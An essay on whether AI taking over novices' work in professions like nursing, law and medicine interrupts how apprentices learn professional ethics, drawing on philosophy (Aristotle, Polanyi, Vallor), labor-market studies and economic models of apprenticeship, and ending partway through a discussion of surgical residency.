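# Professional Ethics After Apprenticeship: What Happens When AI Does the Novice's Work

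## How professional ethics are learned at work, and why AI might interrupt it

Professional ethics are the standards of conduct that members of an occupation expect of one another. For example, doctors should keep patients' secrets, reporters should check quotations, and engineers should examine drawings before signing them. Each such standard, written or not, is a professional norm. Most professions publish codes of norms, and most also train beginners by apprenticeship, in which people learn the occupation by doing its simpler work under experienced practitioners. Hospital residents, junior lawyers and trainee reporters are all apprentices in this sense. Their novice work includes first drafts, easy cases, checking and note-taking. An old line of thought holds that beginners learn much of a profession's ethics from this work and from the people who supervise it. AI systems can now do much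 of the work, and if they do it in place of beginners, the beginners may miss lessons in conduct as well as technique.

A newly qualified nurse on a night shift goes round the ward every few hours, measuring each patient's pulse, blood pressure and breathing and writing the figures on a chart. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) uses the novice nurse's checklist to illustrate an early stage of skill. The novice attends to thresholds and scheduled times, while an experienced nurse notices a change in a patient's breathing or color, often before the monitors detect it. At four in the morning, the novice may be running late, with the patient asleep and the last three readings identical. Writing the same figure a fourth time would take a second and would probably harm no one, but nurses are expected to record only what they measured and to mark a missed reading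 as missed. Each round is therefore practice in both observing patients and recording honestly, and a senior nurse who asks about two identical rows is teaching both. If a sensor and a program fill in the chart, the patient may well get a better record, but the nurse misses both lessons.

The nurse might learn three things from such a round. The first is the rule itself, which takes ten minutes. The second is the ability to notice when the rule applies, for instance to see that copying forward a breathing rate is a false entry, even when everyone on the ward estimates the rate by eye. The third is the disposition to follow the rule despite the consequences, such as leaving an honest gap on the chart when the gap will bring a reprimand. A nurse can pass an examination on record-keeping and still fail to see that the rule covers the 4 a.m. entry, or see it and make the entry anyway. A test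 of rules therefore measures only the first, which is the easiest to acquire. Much of the research on AI and training measures none of the three, since it measures whether trainees can perform a task or whether firms still hire them.

### How practice might teach a norm

Aristotle argued in *The Nicomachean Ethics* that people acquire moral virtue much as they acquire a craft. They become builders by building, and just by doing just acts. Bad builders also come from building, which is why builders need teachers. Aristotle also distinguished the act from the agent. Someone may write a grammatical sentence by luck or at another person's suggestion, but they are a grammarian only if the grammar comes from their own knowledge. Virtue requires more: the agent must know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a settled character. Aristotle gave knowledge the least weight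 of these conditions, and he compared people who study ethics without practicing it to patients who listen carefully to the doctor but follow none of the advice. On this view, a junior who files an accurate chart because the software prompted it is like the person who wrote a grammatical sentence at someone else's suggestion. But on a ward where everybody copies the figures instead of taking readings, the night round trains nurses to copy, and automating it would stop them from learning a vice.

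A profession may not be able to write down everything novices learn from their work before that work disappears. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard reason, which is that much of a master's knowledge is tacit. The master cannot fully put it into words, and others pick it up by working alongside. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reprints a passage in which he says that apprentices who trust and imitate a master absorb, without noticing, even rules that the master follows but could not state. If he is right, nobody can fully list what novice work teaches, and a profession might notice that it has lost a norm only when people start breaking it. Polanyi thought that apprentices had to imitate uncritically, so they pick up the master's bad habits in the same way. Medical educators call what trainees learn from how seniors behave, rather than from the formal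 syllabus, the hidden curriculum.

Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger put less weight on the master. New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning* summarizes their view that newcomers join a community through "legitimate peripheral participation", taking part at its edge and absorbing its ways of acting as they become members. Artyom's *Stories from "Situated Learning"* covers the five apprenticeships they described. Yucatec midwives learned over many years with very little that looked like teaching. Tailors and naval quartermasters also learned successfully, as did "nondrinking alcoholics", who are especially relevant here because they were learning a way of behaving and hardly a craft at all. The meat cutters' apprenticeship failed. Some supermarkets put apprentices at a wrapping machine from which they could not see the experienced men cutting, so they had plenty of novice work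 but learned little from it. On this account, the effect of AI depends on whether it removes newcomers' reason to work near experienced colleagues. Juniors with new tasks may lose little if they still sit among seniors, while those who do the traditional tasks alone at home may already have lost this way of learning.

In *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (1991), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describe five stages from beginner to expert, using driving as an example. The novice changes gear at a fixed speed. The advanced beginner has learned from experience what a straining engine sounds like. Competent drivers choose a plan, and are relieved when they get round the bend and shaken when they skid. Proficient drivers sense at once that they are going too fast but still have to think about what to do, while experts ease off the pedal without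 thinking. The brothers apply the same stages to ethics. A child who has learned never to lie tells a killer where a friend is hiding, regrets it, and adopts a more careful rule, and after enough such experience no longer needs a rule. On their account, people learn by feeling regret or satisfaction about what they have done. A junior who begins a career by approving a machine's output would miss the years of making mistakes and regretting them.

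The Dreyfus brothers say this holds only if their skill model is right, and only in so far as ethical conduct is a kind of expertise. Their support for the model comes from skills outside ethics. In one experiment, the chess master Julio Kaplan added up numbers, presented as beeps at about one a second, while playing five-second moves against a slightly weaker master, and more than held his own. Winning shows who is expert at chess, but the brothers conceded that in ethics, expert conduct is whatever the accepted experts do and approve. They thought this circularity harmless. Selinger and Crease (2002), in *Dreyfus on expertise*, disagreed, complaining that one would never guess from Dreyfus's account that experts could endanger society. Psychologists also dispute the model. Fernand Gobet holds that it badly underrates the part that analysis and search play in expert thought, though Rousse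 and Scapini defend it against him. If Gobet is right, and if ethics resembles chess in this respect, explicit reasoning about cases matters more than the model implies, and classrooms can contribute more to teaching ethics.

None of this explains very well why a beginner should come to care. Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) offers an explanation based on practices, which are cooperative activities such as chess, farming or medicine. Each practice has its own standards of excellence, and some of its goods are available only to people who do it well by those standards. Money and prestige are external goods, which people can get in other ways. A child who plays chess only for candy has every reason to cheat if the cheating will work, but a child who cares about chess would defeat only themselves by cheating. People come to care by submitting to the standards as they play. A trainee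 who hands in a machine's finished work gets the pay and the praise but misses the goods that come only from doing the work well. This matters less for novice tasks such as numbering the pages of a court bundle, which were never much of a practice in MacIntyre's sense.

These accounts differ on whether juniors can learn professional ethics under the arrangement many offices are now trying, in which AI drafts, a junior checks and a senior reviews. For Aristotle, it could work if the checking requires honest acts. For Polanyi, the junior needs to watch the senior at work, and reading the senior's corrections is a poor substitute. For the Dreyfus brothers, it depends on whether a missed error comes back to the junior who missed it. These accounts are all arguments or descriptions, and none is based on a comparison of the later conduct of people who did novice work with that of people who did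 not.

### Vallor on moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied the Aristotelian account to machines. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) argued that automation exposes soldiers to moral deskilling, in which people lose, or never gain, practiced moral judgment because technology removes the occasions for using it. Vallor reasons that virtue requires moral skill. Someone with the skill may still not act well reliably, but without it even a person who sincerely wants to do right will fail. People gain this skill through repeated practice, with a good model to follow at first and correction afterward. As machines take over decisions about whom to attack, when, and with how much force, soldiers stop making the judgments in which they used to exercise restraint.

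The most original part of Vallor's argument is her case against relying on a human supervisor with the power to veto. The supervisor may have only a fraction of a second to decide, may be watching dozens or hundreds of drones, and will tend to trust the computer's judgment anyway. Worse, a person fit to overrule a decision must have made many decisions of that kind, and once machines make them, nobody in the profession gets that practice. She thinks ethics textbooks cannot replace it, and doubts that simulators have the moral weight to do so. She concludes that the profession would lose these skills, and that soldiers would lose courage, honor and compassion with them.

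Vallor granted, for the sake of argument, that the machines might use force better than the best-trained soldiers do. She thought losing the human skill would still be sad, as it would be if people could no longer make beautiful things by hand, even though factories made them. She also argued that sound rules of engagement do not prevent disaster if no one left in the chain of command can apply them expertly. That gives a reason for concern even to readers who care only about how civilians fare, and who might otherwise not mind the loss as long as the machines work.

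She did not think this outcome was inevitable. She wrote that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question that depends on the context of use, and that computers had so far seemed to raise skills about as often as they lowered them. AI might even build moral skill by giving soldiers better information about the morally important features of a battlefield, or feedback on whether their decision-making habits fit the norms of honor and restraint. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* she was more pessimistic about what happens by default, because present economic and political conditions may break the pattern in which automation eventually opens new fields for human expertise. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that delegating technical tasks may free people to cultivate judgment and character.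 It also concedes that a narrow skill may be lost, with no sure remedy, if people always delegate it first, which matters here because novice tasks are the kind that people delegate first.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, disputed that the practice has to happen on the job. He claimed that Vallor's argument works only if military virtue is distinct from ordinary virtue. If a soldier's courage is ordinary courage in a new setting, a decent recruit arrives with most of what is needed and mainly has to learn to read the situation. Hovd used Vallor's own example to argue against her. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people at My Lai, Vietnam, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the advancing troops and the fleeing villagers to stop the killing. Thompson had grown up in a family that prized integrity and denounced the racism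 around it, and he had been a scout and an active churchgoer. Hovd doubted that the army deserved the credit for what Thompson did.

One biography cannot show how much credit belongs to home and how much to the service, and presumably some of the men doing the killing had been to church as well. Still, the objection has some force, because the night nurse's honesty very likely did come from home. But home could not have taught the nurse that a copied breathing rate counts as a lie. If that division is roughly right, people get much of their disposition to act well from their upbringing and learn at work to notice when something is wrong. The damage from losing novice work then depends on whether most misconduct in a given profession comes from people who don't see that they are doing wrong or from people who see it and carry on.

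Writers have since applied Vallor's idea far beyond the army, to doctors among others, but mostly by argument. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) collected 937 papers for *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*. Of these, 584 were empirical, and only 21 of the empirical papers concerned AI. On moral and ethical deskilling, they found mainly conceptual pieces and narrative reviews. They were looking only for harms, so the shortage of data is not due to a skeptical search.

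### Losing a skill and never gaining one

Moral deskilling, as Vallor uses the term, covers two problems that require different evidence. Deskilling in the strict sense is losing an ability because a machine now does the task. Never-skilling is failing to acquire the ability because a machine did the task during training. The term "never-skilling" comes from medical education, in particular from Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*. They also warn of "mis-skilling," which Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes as trainees adopting the machine's errors. Natali (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, similarly distinguishes deskilling from "upskilling inhibition," in which trainees who are always given the answer miss the hard cases that would have taught them to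 diagnose.

Deskilling is easier to detect than never-skilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls deskilling the most visible failure, because earlier assessments show what the doctor used to be able to do, and the simplest to treat, because the remedy is to bring back the practice. A person who never had the skill has no earlier score for comparison. The same is true of conduct, where the absence may not even bother anyone. Charles Ess, writing about autonomy, describes the extreme case, in which people do not suffer from being unfree because they have forgotten, or never learned, what autonomy was about. Because beginners cannot lose norms they have not yet acquired, the worry about apprentices is about never-skilling, and a finding that veteran practitioners lose skills after AI arrives bears on it only by analogy.

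### The transmission argument

Extended from soldiers to the professions at large, the worry becomes an argument in four steps, the transmission argument:

1. Members of a profession learn its norms largely by doing novice work under supervision.
2. AI is taking that work.
3. Nothing else will carry the norms to newcomers.
4. The profession's conduct will therefore worsen.

Evidence that novice work teaches norms would have to follow people for years. It would be strong if similar recruits trained in workplaces with different standards and still behaved differently a decade later in the same sort of job. A difference between people who served long apprenticeships and people who did not would be much weaker evidence, because it might be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who entered each group rather than from the training. If conduct in a recruit's first month already predicted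 conduct at fifty, that would count against the claim.

Researchers can use payroll records, job advertisements and logs of who does what to find out whether AI is taking novices' work. Headcounts alone are not enough, because a firm may keep all its juniors but change what they do. That change would support the claim that AI interrupts ethical learning if the new tasks lacked the old occasions for honesty, and weaken it if they had just as many. Even perfect data on jobs and tasks would not measure anyone's behavior.

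The claim that nothing else will pass on the norms would be much weaker if even one occupation had clearly cut back its apprenticeship, put something in its place and kept its standards. It would be stronger if conduct had slipped in an occupation that shortened its supervised years but kept the same code and courses. Rousse and Scapini propose a possible replacement, which they call "AI-calibrated apprenticeship" and describe as exploratory. Firms would protect some novice roles, give novices bounded but consequential assignments with routine human review, and keep shared libraries of AI failures, so that juniors learn to answer for what the machine helps them produce.

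Conduct itself ought to show up in disciplinary findings, audits of records and people's readiness to report their own mistakes, but these measures can mislead. A fall in reported errors may mean that people made fewer errors or that fewer people admitted them. AI makes the measures harder to interpret. A sensor can chart breathing rates on schedule however busy the ward is, so a hospital's records could become more accurate even as its nurses became less honest. To detect that, a researcher would have to look at the moments when a person must act well without the machine's help or against it, for instance by overruling its output or admitting to having approved its mistake.

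### What else could carry the norms

Professions have several other ways of keeping their members honest, and the argument holds only if all of them fall short. Written codes are the most familiar. They convey rules well but are much worse at conveying the rest of professional ethics, as shown by a story that Hovd takes from the former Army Ranger Paul Scharre. In Afghanistan in 2004, a girl of five or six came toward Scharre's sniper team with some goats, scouting for Taliban fighters. The laws of war made her a lawful target, but nobody on the team raised the possibility of shooting her, then or when they discussed the mission afterward. They were following a norm stricter than the written law.

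Licensing boards and courts test knowledge at entry and punish misconduct afterward. This can get people to act rightly even when they have no disposition to, provided that someone is likely to find out if they don't. On a quiet ward at four in the morning, no one is likely to. An employer can get round that by building the norm into the equipment, with a charting system that rejects any figure without a sensor reading behind it. Hovd considers this kind of shift largely unproblematic as long as the institution as a whole keeps its ethical knowledge, whether in its members' intuitions or in its designs and procedures. Vallor dismissed professional schools more quickly than the other carriers of professional ethics, and her doubt about simulators is a hunch that somebody could test. If the Dreyfus brothers are right about regret, the test should measure whether a simulated mistake hurts people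 enough for them to learn from it.

Selection is the most awkward alternative to the transmission argument. Perhaps professions mostly admit people who already hold the norms, as Thompson seems to have done, and we credit apprenticeship with what parents and admissions committees did. In that case AI would threaten much less than the transmission argument implies. But much of this selection happens during apprenticeship. Senior people watch a junior do hundreds of small jobs, and they stop promoting the one who invents a figure or hides a mistake. When software does those jobs, a firm has to judge the honesty of its future partners from interviews and finished work. Even if novice work teaches nobody honesty, losing it could make a profession's conduct worse, because the profession would be less able to tell who was honest.

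## Whether AI is taking novice work, and whether firms will still pay to train

The second step of the transmission argument is that AI is taking novice work. Firms might be hiring fewer beginners, or hiring as many as before and giving them other work. Economists have good data on hiring but poor data on how juniors spend their time, so most of the evidence concerns the number of jobs, and none of it measures conduct.

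### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed American figures come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into fifths by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do, and compared workers of the same age across the fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three fifths. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total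 employment at these firms grew by about 6%.

The gap came from firms hiring fewer young people. Young workers in the most exposed jobs left their employers less often than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks over to the model, and was flat or rising where they mostly used it to help with work they were doing themselves.

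These findings are consistent with AI doing beginners' work, but the three economists call them descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths fell from about 18 percentage points to 9. Exposed occupations had also gained ground on the others early in the pandemic and lost it before ChatGPT appeared, so forces other than generative AI can clearly affect them. But by November 2022 they were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position, and they have since fallen well below it. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points among ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms, but a national census survey showed a gap of about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

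In January 2026, Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI diagnosis flawed, criticizing an earlier version of the study that had reported a 16% decline. One rival explanation is that interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The August version addresses this fairly well. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the estimate almost unchanged, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. However, the sensitivity measure mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect of higher rates on office work.

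The 19% gets more attention than the results for occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees. In those occupations, young people's employment fell overall, but the more exposed occupations did not do much worse than the less exposed ones. The difference was clearer in occupations with few graduates. The comparison among graduates is weak because almost no job that requires a degree has low exposure. Still, the evidence that AI is displacing beginners is thinnest in the kind of occupation that has a code of ethics and a long apprenticeship.

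French hiring records look similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* gives the figures. The researchers combined administrative records of hires and departures from January 2019 to March 2026 with a survey of firms' use of AI. By March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 were 28% lower than in November 2022 in the most exposed occupations, which include translators and journalists, and 7.5% lower in the least exposed. The difference amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year. Departures of young people also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least, so those already employed were staying longer. Firms that reported using AI intensively had about the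 same total employment as other firms.

Statistics Canada, by contrast, found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The study used labor force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. Youth hiring fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI. The monthly hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 in those jobs fell from 4% in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026, compared with a fall from 3.2% to 3% in the jobs where AI could most easily replace workers. Hiring in coding-heavy jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and co-author Tahsin Mehdi suggested that firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic.

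The Canadian age band is a poor fit for the question because it includes teenagers with shop jobs. The Bank of Canada, also using the Labour Force Survey, found instead that unemployed workers with high exposure to AI had become less likely to find work relative to those with low exposure, while the two groups lost or left jobs at about the same rate. In Sweden, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that young people are finding it harder to get AI-related jobs while older workers' employment rises, and attributes the overall drop in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy. These studies make it fairly likely that exposed work has become harder for young people to enter in several countries, but how much of that is due to AI remains open. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics directorate, says that researchers cannot yet determine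 AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest.

### Fewer juniors, or less for each junior to learn

Suppose one hospital ward cuts its new nurses from ten to eight but still has them fill in the charts. Two people lose their chance to learn, but the other eight still do rounds at four in the morning and have to decide whether to write down a figure they did not measure. They may even get more of the senior nurse's attention. Another ward keeps all ten but lets sensors fill in the charts, so all ten lose that lesson. An economist with payroll data would find a problem only on the first ward. The transmission argument is about what people learn on the job, so by that argument only the second ward has a problem.

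So even if AI had caused the whole 19% gap, that would mainly suggest a future shortage of experienced people, not that the juniors who were hired were learning worse habits. A shortage could harm conduct indirectly, for example if overworked seniors stopped checking work, but that is a separate argument from the one about novice work. The French figures might even be mildly good news for juniors who are hired, since those who stay longer have more time to learn from the same colleagues.

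The flat Canadian figures are not very reassuring either. Mehdi told the Canadian Press, "AI is no doubt reshaping sort of workflows and redefining jobs right now," but thought it might not be eliminating whole jobs. If so, novices could be losing the tasks they learn from while hiring looks normal. The Claude data come closest to describing tasks, but they don't show whether a beginner would otherwise have done the work, or whether a beginner or a partner typed the request. Genre and Parpais, reporting on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, found that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions, so firms do not seem to have started with the work that novices in a profession do.

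Better evidence would come from firms' records of who drafted, checked and signed each piece of work before and after they adopted AI. Without such records, the best way to predict what firms will do with their juniors is to look at why they hired them.

### How juniors pay for their training

Training is expensive for those who provide it, because seniors give up profitable work to teach and juniors can later take what they learn to a competitor. Few juniors can afford to pay for it, and they cannot easily borrow the money because a lender cannot repossess what someone has learned. Instead, they cover the cost by doing routine work for less than it is worth. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) gives as examples junior lawyers buried in paperwork and aspiring chefs who shuck oysters all day.

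For instance, a junior might produce routine work worth $80,000 a year and receive a salary of $50,000. The remaining $30,000 pays for the time seniors spend on training. If software can do the same work for $10,000, nobody will pay $80,000 for it, and the junior has nothing to offer in exchange for the training. The economist Luis Rayo told Kellogg Insight that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing".

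But AI may also make fully trained people more valuable. A lawyer who can direct and correct several AI systems may bill far more than one who worked alone, and the firm can collect part of that during the later years of the lawyer's training. Garicano and Rayo (2025) modeled these two effects in *Training in the Age of AI* and found that the outcome depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", which is the value of what a trained graduate produces with AI's help divided by the value of what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above Euler's number e, about 2.718, the apprenticeship is "guaranteed viable," meaning at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below e, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make apprenticeships collapse.

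If AI alone produces 100 a year, the apprenticeship stays viable when a graduate working with AI produces 300, a ratio of 3, but its viability is no longer guaranteed when the graduate produces only 200, a ratio of 2.

### Why the threshold is e

In the model, whether a law firm trains anyone depends on the constant e. Rayo says the model assumes that apprentices cannot pay up front and cannot simply promise to pay later. We can derive e from a simplified version of the bargain, which is a sketch based on those assumptions and not the paper's own proof.

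Imagine a trainee who works unpaid for T years and then leaves fully trained, able to produce V a year. Both sides discount future income at a rate r, so that money t years away is worth e^(−rt) of its value today. The master could teach everything on the first day, but the trainee would then walk out and earn V somewhere else. So the master teaches gradually. At each moment the trainee must know little enough that it is better to stay and wait for the rest. A trainee who leaves at time t earns x(t), what they can already produce, every year from then on. One who stays earns nothing until year T and V a year after that. The master gets the most work out of a trainee who is just willing to stay, which means teaching up to the level

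x(t) = V · e^(−r(T−t)).

On this schedule the trainee's output grows at the rate r, which is also the rate at which the master discounts it. Every year of training is therefore worth the same to the master in today's money, V · e^(−rT), and the whole apprenticeship is worth

V · T · e^(−rT).

A longer apprenticeship gives the master more years of free work. But a trainee facing a longer wait is more tempted to leave, so the master has to start them at a lower level, and each year brings in less. The master does best with an apprenticeship of length T = 1/r, which is five years at a discount rate of 20%. The trainee then begins at V/e, or about 37% of a graduate's output.

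The master never wanted a trainee who worked below 37% of full output, so an AI system that can do only that much does not change the arrangement. In the example with the graduate worth 300, the trainee starts at about 110, just above the 100 that AI can do alone. The apprenticeship runs as before, and the master earns more from it if AI has made graduates more productive. With the graduate worth 200, the trainee would start at about 74, but nobody will want work at that level when AI does 100 for free. The master has to bring the trainee up to 100 at once and, with less left to teach, cannot keep them as long. Training shrinks from five years to about three and a half. It keeps shrinking as AI's output approaches the graduate's, and when the two are equal the master has no training left to sell.

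This fits Kellogg Insight's account of law firms, in which juniors start on more advanced work, bill more for it at first and finish sooner, so the partners may earn less from them overall. A ratio below e removes the guarantee, but it does not mean that a firm will stop training. In the sketch, if graduates produced 120 a year before AI and 200 with it, the master would earn more from an apprentice than before, even though the ratio is only 2. A ratio of 3 can also fall below e while graduates become much more productive. If AI alone improves from 100 to 200 and the graduate improves from 300 to 500, the ratio drops to 2.5.

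Rayo suggests several ways to keep apprenticeships going when they are no longer profitable. Trainees could accept lower pay for an extended period after they finish, governments could offer grants or loans, or universities could bring students to a level where they are worth more than AI on their first day of work. He prefers the last and would have universities teach general principles. All three are ways of paying for skill, but a graduate who can already judge an AI system's draft may still never have had to own up to a bad one.

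### Learning from worse teachers

The economist Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, asks which master an apprentice will end up with, whereas Garicano and Rayo ask whether a master will take an apprentice at all. In Ide's model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and much of their skill is tacit, so a novice can acquire it only by working beside them. A novice who does this is exactly as skilled in the next period as their expert was. Production needs an expert and a lot of routine work, which novices or machines can do.

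Novices want to work for the best experts and will accept low wages to do it. But wages cannot fall below zero, so the best experts have more applicants than places. Ide sees something like this in the long hours junior associates work at top professional firms. Experts below the top pay their novices a positive wage, and those at the bottom cannot afford to hire anyone.

When machines take over more of the routine tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. The novices the best experts no longer need go to work for less skilled experts, some of whom could not afford to hire before. Output rises at once, both because machines do their tasks better than novices did and because more experts are producing. But the next generation of experts has, on average, learned from worse teachers.

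To illustrate, suppose there are twelve novices and three experts, whose skill levels are 10, 6 and 2. If each expert needs six novices, the two best employ all twelve, and the next generation's average skill is 8. If automation cuts the need to four, the third expert can also hire. All twelve novices still have jobs, but the next generation's average skill is 6. If this continues, Ide shows, long-run growth can slow even though entry-level employment has not changed and novices still get hands-on practice. Total welfare, counting future generations, may also fall. Novices would gladly compensate the best experts for keeping them on, but they have only their labor to offer, and automation has made it less valuable.

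The result depends on automation leaving the best experts with fewer novices. If AI also saves experts so much supervision time that they take on more projects, they may teach more people than before, and growth rises. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement, but admits that it does not yet track where the displaced juniors went. According to some press reports, graduates are taking jobs at smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. Ide recommends that researchers follow juniors across firms and mentors instead of counting entry-level jobs. Answering the ethical question would take similar data.

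Ide's basic model also assumes that all routine work gives novices equal access to the expert. An extension allows for some tasks that teach novices nothing, like working at the wrapping machine, where Lave and Wenger's apprentice meat cutters could not see the men cutting. If AI took only such tasks, novices would lose very little.

### Norms, which neither model prices

Both models are about productive skill, and neither has a term for honesty or care. Any conclusions drawn from them about professional norms are therefore inferences, and some conflict.

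In Garicano and Rayo's model, the master spreads out the teaching to get more cheap work from the apprentice, so the length of an apprenticeship may have little to do with how long the craft takes to learn. But if people acquire norms slowly, through the regret that the Dreyfus brothers describe or by watching how seniors behave, the longer training has given them time to do so as a by-product. Shorter training would remove that time, even if nobody intended it to. In the sketch above, trainees lose the beginning of their training, when they would have done the simplest work. A firm could find that its graduates were as skilled as ever but had spent a third less time being corrected.

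Firms also have only a partial interest in paying for norms. Much of the benefit of an honest chart goes to the patient. A hospital or law firm suffers when someone's dishonesty comes out, so it will spend something to prevent that, but it will tend to spend less than the norm is worth to everyone. Some apprenticeships that are unprofitable for a firm may therefore be worth keeping for the public's sake, which strengthens the case for the subsidies Rayo mentions. By the same reasoning, a ratio above e doesn't ensure that juniors learn ethical norms. The apprenticeship survives because it makes money, and the advanced work that fills it might give juniors fewer occasions to admit a mistake than the drudgery did.

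Even the direction of the effect is harder to predict from Ide's model. Novices who move from the best experts to weaker ones always lose skill in the model, because it ranks experts by skill. But nobody has shown that the most productive partner in a firm is also the most scrupulous. If the top firms succeeded partly by cutting corners, a graduate who ends up at a modest local practice might be less skilled but more honest. Researchers could test this by comparing the disciplinary records of people who began at different kinds of firm, though they would need to account for how the top firms chose their recruits.

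The old bargain could also harm professional conduct. It paid juniors less than the value of what they produced and worked them hard, and a junior who depends on a senior for promotion has a good reason to keep quiet about an error. The nurse is tempted to copy a breathing rate at four in the morning because the round is running late. Software that did half the routine work might leave time to take the reading properly, provided the hospital did not respond by halving the number of nurses.

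## Hospital residency: what long training passes on

After medical school, American doctors usually spend another three to six years in a hospital as residents. They look after patients under senior doctors, called attendings, and gradually take over more of the work. If novice work passes on professional norms anywhere, it should do so here, where the training is long and the supervision close. The evidence is also better than for most occupations. In the 1970s, a sociologist spent a year and a half watching surgeons correct their residents, which allowed direct observation of conduct, but only in one program. Other researchers have used hospital records covering millions of births to compare the patients of doctors who trained in different places, though these records mostly reflect the doctors' skill rather than their conduct.

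### Which mistakes seniors forgave

Charles Bosk based *Forgive and Remember* (1979) on eighteen months he spent with a surgical service while he was a sociology graduate student at the University of Chicago. He joined the surgeons on rounds, in conferences and in the operating room. He divided their errors into four types, which a surgeon writing for the Association for Academic Surgery illustrates with examples from residency.

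A technical error is a failure of manual skill, such as a stitch that does not hold. Surgeons expect everyone to make some because they see surgery as an imperfectly applied science. A judgmental error is choosing the wrong treatment, though colleagues tend to call a choice wrong only when the patient has done badly. A surgeon makes a normative error when, in colleagues' eyes, the surgeon "fails to discharge his role obligations conscientiously". Examples include a resident sleeping through the pager and a junior not telling a senior about something that has happened to a patient.

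A quasi-normative error is a breach of one attending's personal rule. As a resident, the surgeon who wrote the essay learned to find out who was on call before putting in a chest tube. One thoracic surgeon wanted a silk stitch and a dry dressing. Another wanted Vaseline gauze and a stitch of Prolene, a synthetic thread. Each checked in clinic afterward and would not accept the other's method, while the trauma surgeons did not care which method residents used.

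According to *The Moment of Patient Safety*, a study of medical harm in Britain's National Health Service that draws on Bosk, seniors forgave errors of technique and judgment so long as the resident did not repeat them. They saw such errors as part of the job and even as a chance to teach, since bodies vary, medical knowledge is limited, and any surgeon might fail. But they fiercely reprimanded residents for normative errors, including bad timekeeping, which they took as moral failings that reflected on both the resident and the resident's superiors. A resident who sleeps through the pager, for example, may have put their own needs above the patient's.

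The distinction also has a practical basis, because an attending who has gone home for the night knows only what the resident reports. If the resident tears a blood vessel and calls at once, the attending can come in and repair it, but nobody can repair an injury that the resident is hiding. A clumsy resident who reports mistakes is therefore safer than a skilled one who hides them. The same distinction applies to the night nurse's chart, where miscounting a patient's breaths is a technical error and copying the last figure forward is a normative one. The two entries may look identical on paper, so a senior has to watch and ask questions to tell them apart. One chapter of Bosk's book is titled "Routine Surveillance as Social Control".

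Bosk's typology suggests what AI might remove from training. Juniors first practise admitting mistakes on small technical errors, made while a senior is close by and little harm can follow. If software does the small tasks, juniors will have fewer such errors to admit, and the first one they admit may be serious. Robotic surgery could have a similar effect by giving trainees less of the operation to do. But the normative errors that angered seniors most were failures to turn up, answer the pager, tell a senior promptly or treat nurses decently, and had little to do with drafting or checking. A hospital could automate most of its paperwork and juniors would still have all of these duties, at least until its monitors began to alert the attending directly.

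### Answering to colleagues and to patients

Surgeons do much of their forgiving at the morbidity and mortality conference, where they review recent deaths and complications. In *Morbidity and Mortality*, published in Virginia Quarterly Review, the surgeon Pauline Chen describes her own appearance at one. She was on call in her second year of residency when a 65-year-old man recovering from the removal of his esophagus pulled out his breathing tube at 2:40 a.m. His throat had swollen shut. Chen cut an opening in his windpipe, as she had once done on a pig, but it was too late. The senior resident arrived ten minutes after she pronounced the man dead. He complained that she should have kept trying for at least an hour, because now they would have to give some reason for the death, and told her to present the case herself.

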